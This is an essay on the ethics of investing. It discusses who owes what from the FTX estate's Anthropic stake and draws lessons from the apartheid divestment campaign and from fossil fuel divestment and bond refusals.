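The head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX took customers' money and put some of it into Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, the gain on the shares helped to repay the customers, who had never chosen to invest in Anthropic. The investors who bought those shares from the bankrupt exchange have gained far more, although none of their money went to Anthropic. If Anthropic wrongs people by endangering them, both groups have benefited from that wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether benefiting in this way gives people any duties.

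### What happened to the shares

Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, invested $500 million in Anthropic in late 2021 for a stake of about 13.5%, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. Anthropic announced the funding round the following year, so some accounts date the investment to 2022. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) dates the purchase to October 2021 and puts the holding at 44,539,240 shares, which works out to about $11.23 each. At the time, Anthropic had about 40 employees and had not released Claude.

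When Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic, he was illegally using his customers' deposits to make investments and political donations. Money is fungible, and he could afford the shares because he was spending his customers' money, so it matters little whether the particular dollars that reached Anthropic came from a customer's account.

FTX collapsed in November 2022 with $8 billion missing from customer accounts, and Bankman-Fried is now serving 25 years for fraud. Administrators took over its remaining assets, known as the bankruptcy estate, and sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $30 each. In March they arranged to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million. An Abu Dhabi investment company spent $500 million and the trading firm Jane Street $100 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. *FTX Sells Remaining Anthropic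 Shares for $450 Million* (Lazurek, 2024) reports that by early June the estate had sold the other 15 million shares for $452 million, about a third of them to the venture capital firm G Squared.

The two sales raised about $1.336 billion, or $836 million more than FTX had paid. The repayment plan that a US court approved in October 2024 set customers' claims at their dollar value at the time of the collapse and added interest. A customer who had held one bitcoin was therefore owed about $17,000 plus interest and missed the later rise in bitcoin's price.

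At Anthropic's offering price of $83, FTX's old holding would be worth about $37 billion. This assumes a ten-for-one share split since FTX held the shares, which must have happened if Huxiu is right that the holding was worth more than $30 billion at the prices Anthropic proposed before its offering. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gets its much higher figure by multiplying FTX's 2024 stake of 7.84% by a valuation of $1.5 trillion, without accounting for the many shares Anthropic has issued since. The same holding would now be about 2.5% of the company.

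### Two possible wrongs

The theft from FTX's customers is a proven crime. Whether Anthropic wronged the public by exposing it to an unjustified risk is in dispute. We need to keep the two apart because the customers, who were victims of the theft, are beneficiaries of the other possible wrong.

As victims of the theft, the customers had a good claim to the whole $1.336 billion, including the profit. Under the legal principle of *tracing*, if a thief sells your car and buys a painting with the money, you can claim the painting.

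If Anthropic does wrong, FTX's customers also gained from that wrong. Had Bankman-Fried left the $500 million in a bank account, the estate would have had about $836 million less to pay out. Spread over the missing $8 billion, that means a customer who was missing $10,000 recovered about $1,045 because Anthropic succeeded. The customers' money also helped pay for Anthropic's early research. But Lepora and Goodin blame people only if they contribute voluntarily and knowingly, and the customers did neither.

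| Party | Did the money reach Anthropic? | Did they choose the investment? | Gain from Anthropic's rise in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankman-Fried | Yes, but it wasn't his | Yes | None, since he lost the shares |
| FTX's customers | Yes, without their knowledge | No | About $836 million |
| Buyers from the estate | No, it went to the estate | Yes | About $35.6 billion at $83 a share, if they kept everything |

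Bankman-Fried gained nothing in the end from the $500 million he contributed to Anthropic, while the buyers of FTX's stake gained billions without contributing anything. Grigera Naón credits Jane Street with buying the whole stake, but the 3.3 million shares it bought in March would be worth about $2.7 billion, still 27 times what it paid.

### Why an innocent person might have to give up a gain

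The philosopher Robert Fullinwider doubts that people owe anything for benefits they never asked for. In his example, your neighbour pays a contractor to resurface his driveway. While you are away, an enemy of his switches the instructions, and the contractor resurfaces yours instead. Fullinwider thinks you have no duty to pay your neighbour, though it would be generous to do so.

In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt replies that the example is persuasive only because we imagine you paying the full price. Say the work cost £500, more than you would ever have spent on a driveway. If you had to pay £500, you would become a victim too. But if you would happily have paid £200, you can give your neighbour £200 and be no worse off than if nobody had switched the instructions. Butt thinks you owe him that much, provided the enemy can't or won't pay. In his view, someone who won't help to undo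 the effects of a wrong because she profits from them doesn't really condemn it.

Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, agree that innocent people can have such duties. They imagine a man of 50 who discovers that his late father got him into Harvard with a bribe. He has done nothing wrong, and his father's guilt doesn't pass to him. But now that he knows, he ought to give up the cash value of what he gained, and he would be doing wrong if he kept it. He ought to give it up even if a fire has destroyed the waiting list and he can't tell which of 1,000 rejected applicants should have had his place.

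A duty to give up a gain is therefore different from blame for the wrong, and it is usually smaller than a wrongdoer's duty to repair the harm. If a burglar breaks a £5,000 vase while stealing a £100 radio, then gives the radio to his unsuspecting niece, he owes the householder £5,100, but his niece owes only the radio.

### Objections

It can seem unfair to make people pay when they have done nothing wrong. The philosopher Alexandra Couto points out that many of us already accept strict liability, under which people must pay for damage they cause even if they weren't at fault. She argues that anyone who accepts this has a strong reason to accept that innocent beneficiaries should pay too. Her argument won't move people who reject strict liability, and even someone who breaks a window by accident has caused the damage, which an innocent beneficiary has not. But the charge of unfairness is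 fairly weak when we only ask the niece to hand back the radio, since that leaves her where she was before the burglary.

Another worry is that wrongs have endless consequences, and many people gain from them by chance. Goodin and Barry describe someone who takes shelter in a bar after terrorists fly a plane into a building. There he meets a future business partner, and together they make a fortune. He would not be rich without the attack, but he doesn't owe the victims his money. Goodin and Barry call his gain incidental, because he has received nothing that the victims lost.

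Those who bought Anthropic shares from the FTX estate can defend themselves against the charge that they wrongly benefited from the theft. The shares were for sale only because of a fraud, but the buyers paid for them, and the money went towards repaying the people Bankman-Fried had defrauded. Barry and Wiens describe a similar case in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, in which Bill steals John's car and John buys a replacement from Susan. Susan makes a sale because of the theft but owes John nothing. Bankman-Fried has complained about the administrators' decision to sell, and customers would certainly have done better if the estate had waited. But the buyers took the risk that the shares would fall, and they took nothing that belonged to the customers.

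Barry and Wiens think that benefiting from a wrong never creates a duty by itself. On their view, an innocent person owes the victim something only if she *sustains* the wrongful harm by keeping the benefit. She can do this by holding something to which the victim still has a claim, or by keeping benefits from a practice that violates the victim's claims. If Bill steals John's car, sells it and gives Susan the money, she has a duty to John. That duty ends once Bill has fully compensated John, even though she still has money from the theft.

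Goodin and Barry are stricter. If ten students got into Harvard through bribes and only one applicant lost a place as a result, they think all ten should give up their gains, even though one student's gains would be enough to compensate the victim. Christian Barry co-wrote both papers, but in the one with Wiens he doubts that there is any general duty to give up such benefits. The disagreement matters once a wrongdoer or a government has paid the victims in full. Barry and Wiens seem right that the victims then have no further claim on Susan, but this doesn't show that she may keep the money, since there may be other reasons to take it from her, such as discouraging people from stealing cars for their friends.

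The last objection is that people can't always refuse a benefit. FTX's customers received one repayment from many sources and could hardly ask the estate to leave out the Anthropic part, but they could still give that part away later. A better excuse is that they were recovering from a theft, and some had waited years for their savings. Barry and Wiens also allow that a beneficiary may owe less if she has innocently made plans around the money and would suffer badly if she returned it. Even if Anthropic does wrong, it would be harsh to ask a customer for his $1,045 before asking those who bought the stake from the estate for part of their billions.

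### Gains that people seek

Unlike the customers, the buyers could easily have chosen not to buy. Avia Pasternak thinks this matters, as Unterreiner explains in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*. In Pasternak's example, a company knowingly buys from a foreign factory that abuses its workers. If the factory can't fully compensate them, she thinks the company may have to pay them more than it gained from the deal. An innocent beneficiary only has to give up her gain, but the company did wrong by accepting the benefit.

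Goodin and Pasternak's *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing* (2016) argues that even people who can't avoid benefiting from wrongdoing do wrong themselves if they form and act on certain intentions to profit from it.

Unterreiner thinks that Pasternak's rule applies to too many people. His example comes from the film *Thank You for Smoking*, in which a tobacco lobbyist accuses an anti-smoking campaigner of wanting teenagers to die so that the campaigner's budget will go up. The campaigner does benefit from tobacco deaths, and he could have worked for an insurance company instead, but few people would ask him to return his salary. Unterreiner thinks a voluntary beneficiary does wrong only if she mainly intends to use the injustice for her own advantage. On this view, an AI safety charity could keep donations motivated by fear of AI, and Tallinn, who spends the proceeds of his AI investments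 on safety work, would be less open to criticism than someone who invests to buy a bigger house.

Unterreiner's view is harder to apply to Jane Street. The firm presumably bought the shares to make money, and would have been just as pleased if Anthropic had grown without endangering anybody. In that sense it didn't intend to use an injustice. But if a lab grows quickly partly because it takes risks that a more careful company would not, an investor who counts on the growth is also counting on the risks. Under Unterreiner's test, we can excuse her only if we describe what she is counting on very generously. Pasternak's test is easier to apply, because it depends only on whether the investor could have refused the benefit. We could avoid its harsh result for the campaigner by making an exception for people who are working against the wrong.

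### Who has a claim when no harm has happened

The man from Harvard took a place that someone else should have had. If Anthropic imposes an unjustified risk and no catastrophe follows, it is less obvious that anyone has lost anything. But Barry and Wiens count the violation of a right as a wrongful harm even if the victim is no worse off. So if people have a right not to face unjustified risks, as some philosophers hold, the victims are everyone Anthropic has endangered.

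Cheap clothes from sweatshops, an example that Barry and Wiens take from Thomas Pogge, are a closer comparison than John's car, because the investors' gains weren't taken from these people as his car was taken from him. The clothes are cheap partly because the factory underpays its workers, so even a shopper who knows nothing about the factory benefits from money the workers are owed. Similarly, if a lab imposes an unjustified risk, some of its profit may come from neither compensating everyone it endangers nor delaying its models until they are safe. Its shares would be worth less if it had to do either.

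On this account, investors don't have to give up everything they earned. Those who bought the FTX estate's shares paid the equivalent of $3 for a share that sold for $83 in the public offering. If a more careful Anthropic would have been worth $53 a share, only $30 of their $80 gain came from the wrongdoing. Nobody knows the real figure, and a careful Anthropic might even have been worth more, because customers prefer companies they trust.

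It is also uncertain whether Anthropic does wrong at all. Goodin and Barry suggest that people facing this kind of uncertainty could give up a share of the benefit equal to the probability of wrongdoing. If the man thinks there is a 30% chance that his father paid a bribe, and Harvard was worth $100,000 to him, he might give up $30,000. An investor who thinks there is a 30% chance that frontier development is wrong might likewise give up $9 of the $30. Goodin and Barry add that people who want to err on the side of justice may have to give up the whole amount, but that seems too strict for the investor. The man's doubt is about whether his father paid someone, which a cancelled cheque could settle, whereas hers is partly about a moral question on which well-informed people disagree.

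If the investors divided even large gains among everyone, each person would receive very little. The buyers' $35.6 billion comes to about $4.45 for each of the world's 8 billion people, and the customers' $836 million to about ten cents, which is less than it would cost to send. Duus-Otterström examines a dispute about whether beneficiaries owe their gains to the victims or to society at large. The dispute matters less than usual here, because the people at risk include nearly everyone.

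The money would be better spent on something that protects all of them, such as AI safety research or work towards stricter rules. Goodin and Barry similarly propose that the ten students' surplus money could help Harvard prevent bribery. Barry and Wiens also accept that a beneficiary can meet her duty by working to reform the practice that harms people. Money spent this way can do some good before any catastrophe happens.

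However, the investor shouldn't necessarily choose the project herself, because she may be tempted to fund research that makes her own company's products more valuable. A public fund or a tax on the gains would avoid this problem and also collect money from investors who don't think they owe anything.

### What an ordinary AI investor owes

Suppose a woman buys $10,000 of Anthropic shares on the stock exchange because she expects them to rise. The money goes to another investor, so she gives Anthropic almost no help. But she chose the investment for profit after reading about the dangers, and she could have bought shares in a supermarket instead. If Anthropic does wrong and her shares double, she has a stronger duty to give up part of her gain than an FTX customer whose money was stolen.

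If her shares halve instead, she has no gain to give up. But she made the same choice with the same information, so any blame she deserves for buying them is the same. That blame must come from her willingness to profit from a wrong, not from her success. Norway's Graver committee didn't think that benefiting was enough to make someone an accomplice, and Sandbu rejects benefit altogether as a basis for holding investors responsible.

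Whether someone benefited seems a much better guide to who should pay than to who is complicit. Bankman-Fried put $500 million into Anthropic when it was small and made no profit. If we judged people only by what they gained, he would be less culpable than a customer he robbed.

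## Apartheid South Africa and refusing to be associated

Some investors refuse to own a company's shares because they don't want to be associated with what it does. They expect the refusal to change nothing, since they know somebody else will own the shares instead. Their reason is different from a fear of helping the company or of profiting from a wrong, and it is harder to defend. It had many supporters during the campaign to withdraw money from apartheid South Africa.

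Apartheid was a system of laws, in force from 1948 until the early 1990s, by which a white minority classified South Africans by race, decided where each race could live and work, and denied the Black majority the vote. Most people outside South Africa did not defend it, but they disagreed about whether, for example, an American university shared responsibility for it by owning shares in General Motors (GM), which made cars there.

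### From bank loans to university shares

In March 1960, police in the township of Sharpeville shot dead 69 people at a protest against the laws that made Black South Africans carry passes. Alarmed foreign investors moved money out of the country. American banks, including Chase Manhattan, helped steady its finances with new loans, and for most of the decade a group of ten banks kept a $40 million credit open to the government. Students demonstrated at Chase's New York headquarters in 1965, and other opponents of apartheid closed their accounts at the banks. The credit ended in 1969, though by then South Africa needed it less.

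Campaigners were also learning to use shares to influence companies. In 1970 a group that Ralph Nader had launched bought 12 shares in GM and proposed three resolutions, one of which would have put representatives of the public on the board. All three lost badly, but GM then took steps in the same direction (Peat, 1973, *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility*). In January 1971 it appointed its first Black director, Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia. A few months later he broke with the rest of the board to support a church's resolution that GM leave South Africa, but it also lost.

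In August 1972 the World Council of Churches voted to sell its holdings in every company that did business with South Africa. Universities were slower to act. Harvard kept its shares in Gulf Oil, which was pumping oil in the Portuguese colony of Angola, even after students occupied a university building that spring to protest the investment.

### The Kew Gardens principle

A Yale seminar on demands of this kind led to *The Ethical Investor* (1972), by John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann. They argue that every company has a duty to avoid and correct the injuries it causes, which they call the "moral minimum". A car maker that pays Black workers less than white workers for the same job must stop, but has no duty to build those workers a hospital.

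A shareholder doesn't set anyone's wages, so the book needs another reason for her to act. It finds one in the murder of Kitty Genovese in Kew Gardens, New York, in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had seen or heard the attack and done nothing. According to what the authors call the Kew Gardens principle, a person should act against an injury she didn't cause if someone is in serious *need*, if she has enough *proximity* to know about it, if she has the *capability* to help, and if she is the *last resort* because nobody else is likely to. (Proximity here is mostly a matter of knowing, unlike in Lepora and Goodin's framework.)

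A university that owned GM shares in 1972 met most of these conditions. Black South Africans clearly needed help, students had made sure the trustees knew, and the university could vote and speak at shareholder meetings. It is less clear that the university was the last resort, since GM had many other shareholders. When many people could help, this condition can excuse all of them at once, as supposedly happened in Kew Gardens. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, went back to the trial records and found that the evidence doesn't support the story of the 38 witnesses. The principle doesn't depend on that story, though.

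Peat thinks the authors rely too heavily on a metaphor. He complains that they skip the question of cause and never examine what it means to be an investor, though trading shares on an exchange is very different from supplying venture capital. This is a good objection if the principle is supposed to show that shareholders are complicit. But a neighbour who ignores a scream has failed to help, which doesn't make her complicit in the murder. The principle would apply just as well to someone who owned no GM shares but was a friend of its chairman.

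On this view, shares matter mainly because they give their owner some influence, so the principle gives owners little reason to sell them. Selling is like moving to a quieter street instead of helping a neighbour. The Yale authors accept this. They regard selling as a desperate measure for when everything else has failed, and they assume that nobody in a modern economy can have a "clean" portfolio. Peat reports that they rank twelve tactics by aggressiveness, with declining to invest the mildest, selling hardly stronger, and public statements the most aggressive, ahead even of going to court.

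Simon defended Harvard on these grounds in a letter to the Harvard Crimson, also headed *The Ethical Investor*. He wrote that he knew of no other university that had committed to investigating a particular company's harmful practices and trying to correct them.

### The Sullivan Principles

Leon Sullivan made the most ambitious attempt to use influence from inside. In 1977, a year after police fired on protesting schoolchildren in Soweto, he published a code of conduct for American companies in South Africa. Signatories agreed to desegregate their canteens and toilets, pay equally for equal work, train and promote Black employees, and help with needs such as housing and schools. Peat cites a newspaper investigation from 1972, five years before the code, which found that only about 10% of American companies' South African subsidiaries were trying to improve conditions for their Black workers.

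Twelve companies signed at first, and more than a hundred eventually did. The code was also convenient for universities, which could keep their shares in the companies that signed and sell the rest.

The code changed conditions at work, but a Black engineer whom it helped to promote still couldn't vote or buy a house in the white suburb where his colleagues lived. His employer still paid taxes to the government, and some employers sold it vehicles or computers. In 1984 Sullivan added a requirement that companies work against apartheid itself, and in 1985 he gave the government two years to abolish it. When the deadline passed in 1987, he called on American companies to leave. He thought his code had done some good for the people who worked under it, but it hadn't ended apartheid.

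Sullivan set a deadline, which made it possible to tell whether his strategy had failed. An investor who says she is staying to change a company should be able to say what she wants to change and how long she will wait. If she can't, she is hard to distinguish from one who simply wants to keep the shares.

### What selling the shares did

By the end of the 1980s about 150 educational institutions had sold their South African holdings, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. In 1986 the US Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto.

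The economists Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and C. Paul Wazzan examined the financial effects in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999). They used event studies, which compare how a share moved around the time of some news with how it would be expected to move given the rest of the market. Suppose a large pension fund announces that it will sell its shares in companies with South African operations. The market rises 1% that day, but shares in these companies, which usually rise as much as the market, gain only 0.4%. The announcement may have lowered their price by 0.6%.

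Teoh and colleagues studied how financial markets responded to news of sanctions, shareholder pressure and companies' decisions to leave South Africa. They found little discernible effect on the value of American companies and banks with business there, or on South Africa's financial markets. They think this is because the companies did little of their business in South Africa. A company that earned 1% of its profits there would lose only about 1% of its value even if it had to abandon those operations without compensation. They also suggest that the boycott mostly moved shares from investors who cared about apartheid to investors who didn't.

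An event study can miss small effects. If a share moves by about 2% on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons, averaging over 100 separate announcements reduces the noise to about 0.2%, so an effect of 0.1% would still go undetected. An event study can also miss effects investors saw coming. But if selling had badly hurt these companies, the study would probably have detected it.

In a 2014 lecture reported by the Daily Bruin (2014), Welch said that even the 1986 sanctions, which restricted trade and bank lending, had made no significant difference to share prices in Johannesburg. Sam Appel, a student in the audience, thought this missed the point because divestment is a political tool rather than an economic one.

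Some evidence supports Appel. In 1989 Stephen Davis, who now works on corporate governance at Harvard, helped direct a survey and focus groups on political attitudes in South Africa. In *Response to why divestment fails*, Davis agrees that sanctions cost the country only about 0.5% of its national product, but says economic damage was never the aim. He found that the more white South Africans feared becoming pariahs, the more resigned they were to giving up apartheid.

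Davis was defending the conclusions of his own research, and the survey can't show how much American universities contributed to this fear. White South Africans had also lost access to international cricket and rugby and were living through an uprising. Still, a country becomes a pariah through many separate refusals, most of which achieve very little alone.

### Why one bank's refusal did more

On 31 July 1985, shortly after the government declared a state of emergency in parts of the country, Chase Manhattan decided to stop renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed. The rand lost about a third of its value against the dollar within weeks. At the end of August the government closed the currency and stock markets for several days, and then stopped repaying about $14 billion of foreign debt.

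If a university sells $10 million of GM shares, GM doesn't have to pay anybody, because shares never fall due. But if a bank won't renew a $10 million loan, the borrower has to find $10 million. South Africa owed foreigners about $24 billion, more than half of it due within a year, so it had to repay or renew more than $1 billion a month.

Selling shares and refusing to lend also differ in how other investors respond. If a university's sale lowers the share price at all, it attracts buyers who don't mind apartheid. When a large bank stops lending, the remaining banks worry that the borrower may not be able to repay them, and each has a reason to get out before the others. In 1985 one lender's departure helped drive the rest away, although a lender who says that someone else would have taken her place is often right.

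Willard Butcher, Chase's chairman, later explained that the bank had stopped lending to South Africa because the country had become too risky, and that he had never meant to bring about political change. Campaigners deserve some credit, since they had spent twenty years making South African loans embarrassing for American banks, but much of the risk came from the uprising in the townships. The universities that divested on principle seem to have had little financial effect, while Chase helped to cause a financial crisis by protecting itself. If refusals are good only for their results, Chase's was the better one. Anyone who still admires the universities more must think that a refusal can be worth making for other reasons.

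### Cahn's puzzle about selling

In 1987 the philosopher Steven Cahn pointed out a difficulty for people who think it is immoral to own shares in companies that invest in South Africa. To sell a share, you need a buyer. If it is immoral to own the share, and also immoral to entangle someone else in an immoral policy, then it is immoral to sell.

Gordon and Sadowsky (1989), in *Morally Principled Divestiture?*, reject two replies. Daniel Cohen had said that selling is only a means of pressuring the South African government. Gordon and Sadowsky answer that a good end doesn't excuse immoral means, so anyone who accepts Cahn's premises still has a problem. Kerry Walters had compared the seller to an employee who resigns from an immoral job knowing that someone will replace her. Gordon and Sadowsky think the cases differ because the employer himself decides to hire a replacement, whereas the seller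 entangles the buyer directly.

They suggest that an owner might give up her shares without selling them. Cahn replies that this would leave the other owners more deeply involved. If a company has 100 shares and one owner destroys ten, each remaining share goes from 1% of the company to about 1.1%.

The puzzle depends on the idea that a share taints whoever holds it. A buyer on the stock exchange has already decided to buy, usually doesn't know who is selling, and would probably have got the same share from someone else within seconds. It therefore seems a stretch to say that the seller drew him into wrongdoing. Some buyers may even want the shares in order to vote against the company's policies. But Cahn's argument does show that wanting to be rid of the shares isn't enough to justify selling them, since another person will then hold them. People who never buy the shares and banks that let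 a loan expire don't face this problem, because they have nothing to pass on.

### Moral taint

If owning shares does contaminate people, it must do so through moral taint, which is said to come from association with wrongdoing that one neither caused nor intended. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah brought this idea to the debate over divestment in *Racism and Moral Pollution*.

Marina Oshana defends a version that applies even to associations people didn't choose. Suppose a white South African inherits a house and learns that her grandfather bought it cheaply after the government had forced out a family of another race. She has done nothing wrong, so guilt would be out of place. But Oshana thinks it makes sense for her to feel shame and to make amends, because the connection has damaged her moral character in some way, even though she came by it through bad luck.

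On this view, an investor has a reason to sell if her tie to apartheid is close enough to reflect on her, even if she has made no difference to it. Her tie is easier to break than that of an heir, who can't change who his grandfather was, because she can sell her shares. If she keeps them after learning what the company does, she can no longer attribute the connection to luck.

Sandbu doesn't think taint can explain what investors are responsible for. He points out that people rarely regard investors as tainted, but often stigmatise innocent employees of disgraced companies, such as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen or the bank Lehman Brothers. A receptionist at Lehman may have struggled to find another job, while its shareholders faced little stigma.

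Someone who believes in taint can fairly reply that stigma is only what people think, and people can be wrong about who is tainted. But then we need a way to tell who really is. If the investor is tainted and the receptionist isn't, that is presumably because the investor supplied money, expected a profit or had more say over the company. Those are grounds for responsibility apart from taint, which adds little to them. If the investor is tainted only because she feels ashamed, her taint depends on how sensitive she is, and a shareholder who never thinks about South Africa isn't tainted at all.

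Smith thinks shareowners become morally tainted by taking part in the stock market as a whole and benefiting from wrongs. If so, a university does not reduce its taint by selling its GM shares and buying shares in a supermarket chain.

### Clean hands and integrity

The principle of keeping clean hands is that people should refuse to do wrong themselves, even if somebody else will do it instead. This is reasonable, but it doesn't tell a university trustee whether owning GM shares is wrong. She needs another argument to show that it is, perhaps that shareholders take part in what the company does or that the company acts on their behalf. If she accepts such an argument, she can't defend owning the shares on the grounds that another investor would buy them.

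Integrity has more to do with the particular person. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with young children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George strongly opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will probably go to a man who will pursue it with more enthusiasm. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they do overall, seem bound to tell George to take the job. Williams thinks this ignores that George's opposition is part of what his life is about. He thinks each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, and that we can't treat our deepest commitments as preferences to add up with everyone else's.

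A trustee who had spent years fighting segregation in Alabama might have felt the same about owning shares in a company that segregated its canteens. Her reason to sell would have been weaker than George's reason to refuse, because she was not going to do the company's work. It would also have depended on her commitment to racial equality. A trustee who had never thought much about racial equality would not have had this reason to sell, though she could have had others.

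It is uncertain whether institutions can have integrity in this sense. A church that preaches racial equality has something like a commitment, while a mutual fund that promises only good returns does not. Universities are somewhere in between. Peat notes that a university may have to act out of political necessity because the alternative is "a mob outside the president's door". Political necessity may be a good enough reason to sell, but it is unrelated to integrity.

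### Protest without results

Thomas Hill's 1979 essay *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* is about people who can denounce a great wrong but have no hope of stopping it. Hill thinks they can still have a good reason to speak, because by protesting they can dissociate themselves from a group that is doing wrong and make clear whose side they are on.

Refusing to invest counts as a protest of this kind only if other people know about it. Thousands of investors sell GM shares every day because they need cash or expect the price to fall, and a university that sold in 1985 without explanation would have looked just like them. In most cases, therefore, the announcement conveys more of the protest than the sale does, which fits the Yale authors' ranking of public statements above selling.

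A protest also has to be sincere. If a university had denounced apartheid but kept its shares until the price recovered, people would have wondered how strongly it objected. Selling helps because people are more likely to believe an objection from an owner who has given something up for it. But an owner can also protest at the annual meeting without selling, as Sullivan did in 1971.

A protest doesn't need to succeed, but people can be criticized for choosing a gesture when they could do something effective. If a bank had denounced apartheid every week in 1985 while renewing its loans to the South African government, few people would have admired the denunciations.

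### Whether refusing is self-indulgent

Critics say that people who refuse to be associated with a wrong, regardless of the results, care more about their own purity than about the victims. Helen Suzman, who opposed apartheid in South Africa's parliament for more than thirty years, was against sanctions because she thought they would do more harm than good. If an American company closed its factory, its Black workers lost their jobs, and the students who had demanded the closure felt better about their university.

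Williams discussed this charge in a later essay. He thinks a person is self-indulgent if she is thinking about herself and how admirable she is for refusing, but not if she is thinking about what she refuses to do. George can refuse because he is appalled by the idea of developing anthrax as a weapon, without thinking about his integrity.

We can rarely see where someone's attention is, so it helps to ask two further questions. The first is who bears the cost of refusing. An investor who gives up her own profit is less open to the charge than one whose refusal costs a stranger his wages. The evidence from Teoh and colleagues helps her, since a sale that barely affects the company probably doesn't put anyone out of work.

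It also matters whether the victims want her to refuse. Many leading opponents of apartheid, including the African National Congress and Archbishop Desmond Tutu, asked foreigners to withdraw their money. Surveys of Black South Africans gave conflicting results, partly because of how interviewers worded their questions, so nobody could claim to speak for all of them. But it is strange to accuse people of self-indulgence for withdrawing their money when Tutu had asked them to.

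The argument that staying invested allows influence is stronger against investors who sell to bring about change than against those who sell to avoid being associated with a company. It also depends on whether the investor has any influence and uses it. Influence was possible, since campaign groups got GM's attention with 12 shares and Sullivan persuaded more than a hundred companies to change how they treated their workers. But most universities that owned GM shares had no plan like his. A university could also have sold nearly all its shares and kept its right to speak at the annual meeting, since 12 were enough.

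### Refusing to invest in AI

If a person decides not to buy Anthropic shares because she objects to frontier AI, nobody can learn of her objection from the refusal alone. Nearly everyone else on Earth also owns none, mostly because they are poor, uninterested or think the price is too high. Her refusal can't be a protest until she tells someone, but a private refusal can serve other purposes.

| Reason for refusing | Is a private refusal enough? | What else the reason needs |
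|---|---|---|
| Moral taint | Yes | A real wrong, and a tie close enough to reflect on the investor |
| Clean hands | Yes | A separate argument that investing is wrong |
| Integrity | Yes | A commitment that the investor already lives by |
| Withholding approval | Yes | A purchase that other people would have noticed |
| Protest | No | An audience that knows the reason, and sincerity |

Investors can withhold approval without saying anything, as Wei Dai did when he declined to invest in Anthropic. Not wanting to signal approval is a strong reason for a respected person to decline when a young company asks them to be one of its first backers, because other investors and new employees may take their investment as a recommendation. The reason hardly applies to someone buying ten shares on the stock exchange, since nobody would see her purchase that way.

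People who publicly refuse to own AI shares also have to explain themselves more than the opponents of apartheid did. A university that sold its shares in 1985 could assume that everybody knew what was wrong with racial segregation. Someone who announces that she won't own shares in Anthropic has to say what she thinks the company is doing wrong, and many listeners will disagree.

Her refusal may also seem insincere if she pays for the company's products. Subscribing to Claude gives Anthropic money, unlike owning its existing shares, even though owning shares may feel like a closer association.

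## Fossil fuel companies and the kind of security held

Selling shares in General Motors did little to South Africa's finances, but one bank's refusal to renew its loans there helped bring on a crisis. Opponents of the fossil fuel industry are also coming to think that refusing to lend does more than selling shares. For years they mainly asked investors to sell shares in coal, oil and gas companies, but some investors now keep the shares and refuse to buy the companies' new bonds. Whether this is the better approach depends partly on the philosophical question of whether someone who owns part of a company bears more responsibility for what it does than someone who lends to it.

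### From selling shares to refusing credit

The fossil fuel divestment campaign began at American colleges in about 2011. In 2012, students at Harvard took it up, and the climate group 350.org started a public list of institutions that had promised to divest, which the environmental group Stand.earth now runs. In CleanTechnica's *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025), Lindsay Meiman of Stand.earth explains the campaign's premise that if it is wrong to wreck the climate, it is also wrong to profit from the damage.

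The list had 1,485 institutions with assets of $39.2 trillion in October 2021, according to Stand.earth's *1485 institutions with assets over $39.2 Trillion have committed to divest* (2021). Stand.earth's *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database* now shows 1,731 institutions and $40.76 trillion. In five years, the number of institutions has grown by about a sixth and their assets by only 4%. These sums are the total assets of every institution on the list, not the money withdrawn. A pension fund with $100 billion that promises to sell $1 billion of coal shares adds $100 billion to the total.

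Some institutions that committed early to divestment now disclose less. In 2021 Harvard said it would let its remaining fossil fuel investments run out. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Resumes Climate Updates After Skipping Report Last Year* (2026) reports that the university's endowment managers published no climate report in 2025 and that their October 2026 update left out the share of the endowment in fossil fuels. The 2024 report had put funds that explore for and develop fossil fuels at under 2%. In *Harvard Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment. Has It Kept Its Promise?* (Hernandez, Mancini and Santelli, 2026), student campaigners complain that the university has in effect broken its word. That may be too strong, since a promise to let old investments expire allows Harvard to hold some of them for years. But without the figure, nobody outside the university can tell whether they are expiring.

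The University of Cambridge described a wider retreat in 2025, when legal and political pressure led a wave of financial firms to leave investors' climate coalitions. Oil companies have backtracked too. According to IPE, BP asked its shareholders in 2026 to let it abandon climate reporting commitments they had endorsed in 2015 and 2019.

In June 2026 an association of Swiss pension funds and insurers, SVVK-ASIR, gave up on persuading seven oil companies, including ExxonMobil, Chevron and Saudi Aramco. It had worked with each company on up to ten targets. Its managing director told IPE that some had met one target and others none. The association advised its members to stop buying the companies' bonds, but to keep the shares and continue voting them. Members with more than $270 billion between them plan to stop buying the bonds, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Funds With $270 Billion to Blacklist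 Big Oil’s Bonds*. Their holdings of these bonds are much smaller than that. Publica, the Swiss federal pension fund, manages 44.9 billion francs and held 10 million francs of the bonds, about 0.02% of its assets.

In the same month, Ethos, another Swiss investor, decided by contrast to exclude the shares of any company developing new oil and gas projects. Its chief executive told IPE that Ethos could have stopped at refusing new debt, but wanted to be clear.

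Both decisions grew out of a complaint about companies that won't change course. Few campaigners think an oil company wrongs anyone by supplying an ambulance with diesel. Their case is strongest against new oil fields and pipelines, which will still be running when emissions ought to be close to zero. Urgewald's *Investing in Climate Chaos 2026* (2026) finds that institutions hold over $6.5 trillion in the shares and bonds of fossil fuel companies, more than 95% of it in companies with plans to expand. Some of the bonds have very long terms, including one from Petrobras, Brazil's national oil company, that matures in 2115.

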